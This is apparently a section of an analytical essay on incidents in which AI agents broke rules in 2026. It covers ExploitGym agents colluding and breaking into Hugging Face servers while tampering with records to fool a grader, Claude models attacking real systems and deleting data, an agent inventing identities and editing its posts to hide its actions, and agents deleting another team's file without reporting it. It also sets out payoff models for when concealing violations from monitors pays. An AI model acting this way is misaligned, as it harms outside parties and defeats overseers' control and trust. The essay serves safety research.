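A newer set of tests supports the same conclusion. On 1 December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1% each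 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

Gray Swan counts careless damage as well as tampering. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The title of TechRadar's article on the results sums up the case for such tests: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The improvement is probably real, since it appears in two separate sets of tests. But both measure behaviour in situations the testers had thought of, and Anthropic had no warning from its audits before release of the incident that now worries the company most.

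### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Outside investigators studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and the messages the agents had exchanged (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

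The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at attacking software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. ExploitGym's designers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, agents can't obtain the flag through the intended flaw.

Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking its target. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and therefore expected a grader to check how they got the flag, so they set out to fool that grader.

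About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

This was boundary crossing, the third of the four grades, on a far larger scale than in the case of the evolved radio. The agents also tampered with records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it ran, although every case the investigators found was a small trial. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents never managed to erase the record of what they had already done. When they discussed altering records, they wrote about fooling an automated grader, not people. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

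OpenAI's scoring did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, although the agents acted as though it might. They could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated on the first night. An exhaustive search for the highest score would not have needed the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack could not improve on a perfect result. The most extreme behaviour in these records therefore came from a wrong guess about the objective, not from an unusually thorough search for its maximum.

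People also had chances to stop it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. OpenAI took the store offline after an outage on 4 July, replaced it, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later wrote that compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes her reasons: the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and length of their projects, and their deceptiveness. These are sensible things to track, but the percentage is not based on any measurement, and the agents were still putting all of this effort into passing a test.

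### Four cases at Anthropic

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Anthropic found them when it reviewed its records after the Hugging Face incident became public. In each case, Anthropic had asked a model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered.

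| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found a working internet connection early on | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Went looking for its target after the test shut it down | Broke into unrelated systems nearby |
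| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Could not abort its task | Broke into other organisations' systems |

All four cases are boundary crossing, and the deleted records were real damage. The malicious package was online for less than an hour, and fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes these machines all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

Each model worked alone. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal apart from the exercise. The internal research model stopped attacking one company when it recognised the company's name, but this was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

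For these cases, unlike most, the number of runs searched is known. The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, made up three of the incidents. A much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

But the average doesn't show how much the situation matters. Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The incidents were rare partly because few test runs combined a blocked task with an open connection.

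### False identities and a borrowed wiki

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model then did things that AISI hadn't authorised. According to AISI's incident report, which Moody quotes, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to win a real maintainer's approval. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages to real people, some of which contained harmful files.

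This case also involved boundary crossing, and it affected outsiders much more directly than the GPT-4 test in which researchers suggested hiring a worker. Unlike Anthropic's four cases, it included concealment. The passages Moody quotes describe attempts and mention no damage to the project's users.

In a separate case, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to cooperate on their tasks. From 26 May, they made some edits under an administrator's name, from an account with a nearly identical username. Nobody has explained why. The agents crossed boundaries by using a stranger's website and posing as its administrator, but Moody mentions no attack on the site's readers or anyone else.

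### What kind of search produced these acts

Mythos 5 chose its plan early and hardly compared it with alternatives. It decided to publish the package within its first 70 actions, after reading a document in the exercise that suggested the idea. Carrying out the plan took more than 1,300 further actions, nearly all of them attempts to get past ordinary obstacles. For example, it needed an email account, and when one provider turned it away, it tried the next. Each step was a familiar kind of task, and the model never reconsidered the plan as a whole.

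Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that the model must not touch systems outside the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A planner that reconsidered all its options at each step would have no reason to behave this way.

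The Hugging Face agents compared more approaches. One agent, which had a larger budget than most, sent hundreds of assignments to others. It had them explore three broad ways to fool the imagined grader: swapping the target program for an easier one, tampering with the records, and tampering with the grading. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. This was real planning over several days, but the agents still searched among a handful of approaches.

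The attack began as a side project. One agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might be useful, another found working passwords a day later, and agents broke in the next morning. After an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agent with the large budget assigned a few tasks, found no link to its own target and seems to have stopped pursuing the attack.

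An agent breaking into a computer system can tell whether each step succeeded, because a password either works or it doesn't. The cleaning robot had no such feedback on the six steps it needed to unscrew a camera. The message board also let all the agents build on any one agent's success. A search that looks only one or two steps ahead can therefore find a long chain of unlikely steps.

The search behind the July attack probably started two months earlier, in training, which is another reason some of the steps were familiar. On 8 May an agent in training needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet but had no connection, so it tried to get one by breaking into the package store. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note in the store asking other agents for it. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store. During this period OpenAI trained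 the research model that later led the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training had accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training like this will tend to produce such behaviour. He considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training can favour breaking the rule whenever that brings more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying it. One way to write the condition is

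s_break × R − d × P > s_obey × R

where R is the reward for success, P is the penalty, d is the chance of getting caught, and s is the chance of success with or without breaking the rule.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for success and loses 15 if it is caught breaking a rule. It succeeds 40% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it. Obeying earns 4 points on average. If a monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule earns 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 points, so training favours obedience. If the agent learns to evade the monitor so well that only a fifth of violations are caught, breaking the rule earns 9 − 3 = 6 points, and training favours that instead. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe.

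Impossible tasks make this much worse. When obeying earns nothing, breaking the rule pays unless the monitor catches at least 60% of violations.

Baum also expects training to favour *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that suits its task, even if nobody scores the reasoning. If reasoning leads to a rewarded violation, training reinforces both. He adds that separate alignment training may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two settings apart could learn to obey in only one of them.

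Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works out when a penalty leads to concealment instead of honesty. In his model a cheat earns v if it goes unpunished, a detected cheat loses its reward with probability p, cheating costs k in effort, and hiding it costs a further c. The payoffs are

- Open cheating: v(1 − p × d_open) − k
- Concealed cheating: v(1 − p × d_hidden) − c − k

Suppose v and p are both 1, k is 0.1, c is 0.3, and detection catches 80% of open cheats and 20% of hidden ones. Open cheating then yields 0.1 and concealed cheating yields 0.4. If honest work on a solvable task yields 0.7, the penalty is enough to deter cheating on that task. On an impossible task, honest work can't succeed and giving up yields nothing, so concealed cheating is the best choice unless reporting the task as impossible yields more than 0.4.

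A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean either good conduct or good concealment, which affects how far figures like Gray Swan's can be trusted. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) similarly find that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives and agents can't predict when an audit will come. If agents can erase the evidence, designers have to make violations less worthwhile, for example by giving credit for stopping. Anthropic's replays fit this finding. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

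These conditions compare two kinds of behaviour as if both occurred in training. They don't show that an agent in training will ever try the violation, and a reward can't strengthen behaviour that never happens. The power-seeking theorems have the same gap, but for these conditions the OpenAI records fill part of it. Agents in training did come across the forbidden behaviour, on ordinary tasks that happened to be impossible, and apparently gained from it.

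Other evidence is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) takes models that developers had trained to follow a set of rules and rewards them for answering harmful requests. The models still remembered their rules but argued that the rules didn't cover the request, much as Baum would expect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its own training runs but saw no increase as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for signs that reinforcement learning had taught Olmo 3, an open model, to prioritize its grader over its task, and found none. Whether training teaches violations seems to depend on which violations the tasks let go unpunished, and the incentive condition alone can't determine that.

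The condition also doesn't fit the July attack directly, since the attack could gain the agents nothing. It fits only with the payoffs the agents expected. They thought a calculated flag alone would fail, and they acted as if concealment were very valuable.

### Faulty tests and misread surroundings

A much simpler explanation is that the tests were broken and the models misidentified their environment. Anthropic said something similar in July, when it first described three of its cases as closer to operational failures. It still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them.

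Some of the evidence supports this view. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when Anthropic replayed its run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. After a message stated outright that it was dealing with the live internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents faced a test that contradicted the specification. The five models that cheated did so in 88% of the original episodes, and adding one sentence stating which of the two took priority cut that to zero. Many of those agents had resolved an ambiguity in the convenient direction, and the added sentence removed the ambiguity.

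Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's actions one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but during the incident it had clearly done so about 1% of the time. When Anthropic strengthened the signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the stronger signs. Anthropic no longer thinks that an honest mistake explains this case, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

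The other incidents are even harder to explain as misunderstandings. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. AISI had deliberately connected its agent to the internet, and an agent that rewrites its own posts after someone challenges them knows that someone objects. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

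The two explanations are compatible. A faulty test makes the harmful act possible and blocks the honest route, and a model that has learned in training to keep going then takes the harmful one. Fixing the tests is worth doing because it removes the opportunity, but people will also give agents impossible tasks and open connections in ordinary work.

### Who has seen the evidence

Nearly all the serious cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which the agent's job is to break into something and the developer has switched off the usual safeguards. A model that has just read instructions to attack one machine is much more likely to propose attacking another. Anthropic therefore thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The May agents are a partial counterexample, since they were filling in a spreadsheet and looking for a protein database when they began to probe the package store.

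Except for Anthropic's searches, the records don't include the number of comparable runs that ended without incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, but the investigators received transcripts chosen because the agents had used the message board or taken part in the break-in. Nearly all the agents that found the board during the attack joined in, but the transcripts don't show how often agents with impossible tasks simply gave up.

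Developers also decide most of what outsiders learn. OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki for months before the story came out. For the Hugging Face incident, it limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The investigators had six days on site and couldn't question the research model that led the attack. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

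Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The only public account of how the behaviour arose is OpenAI's own, and nobody has published an answer on whether the agents would have done something worse.
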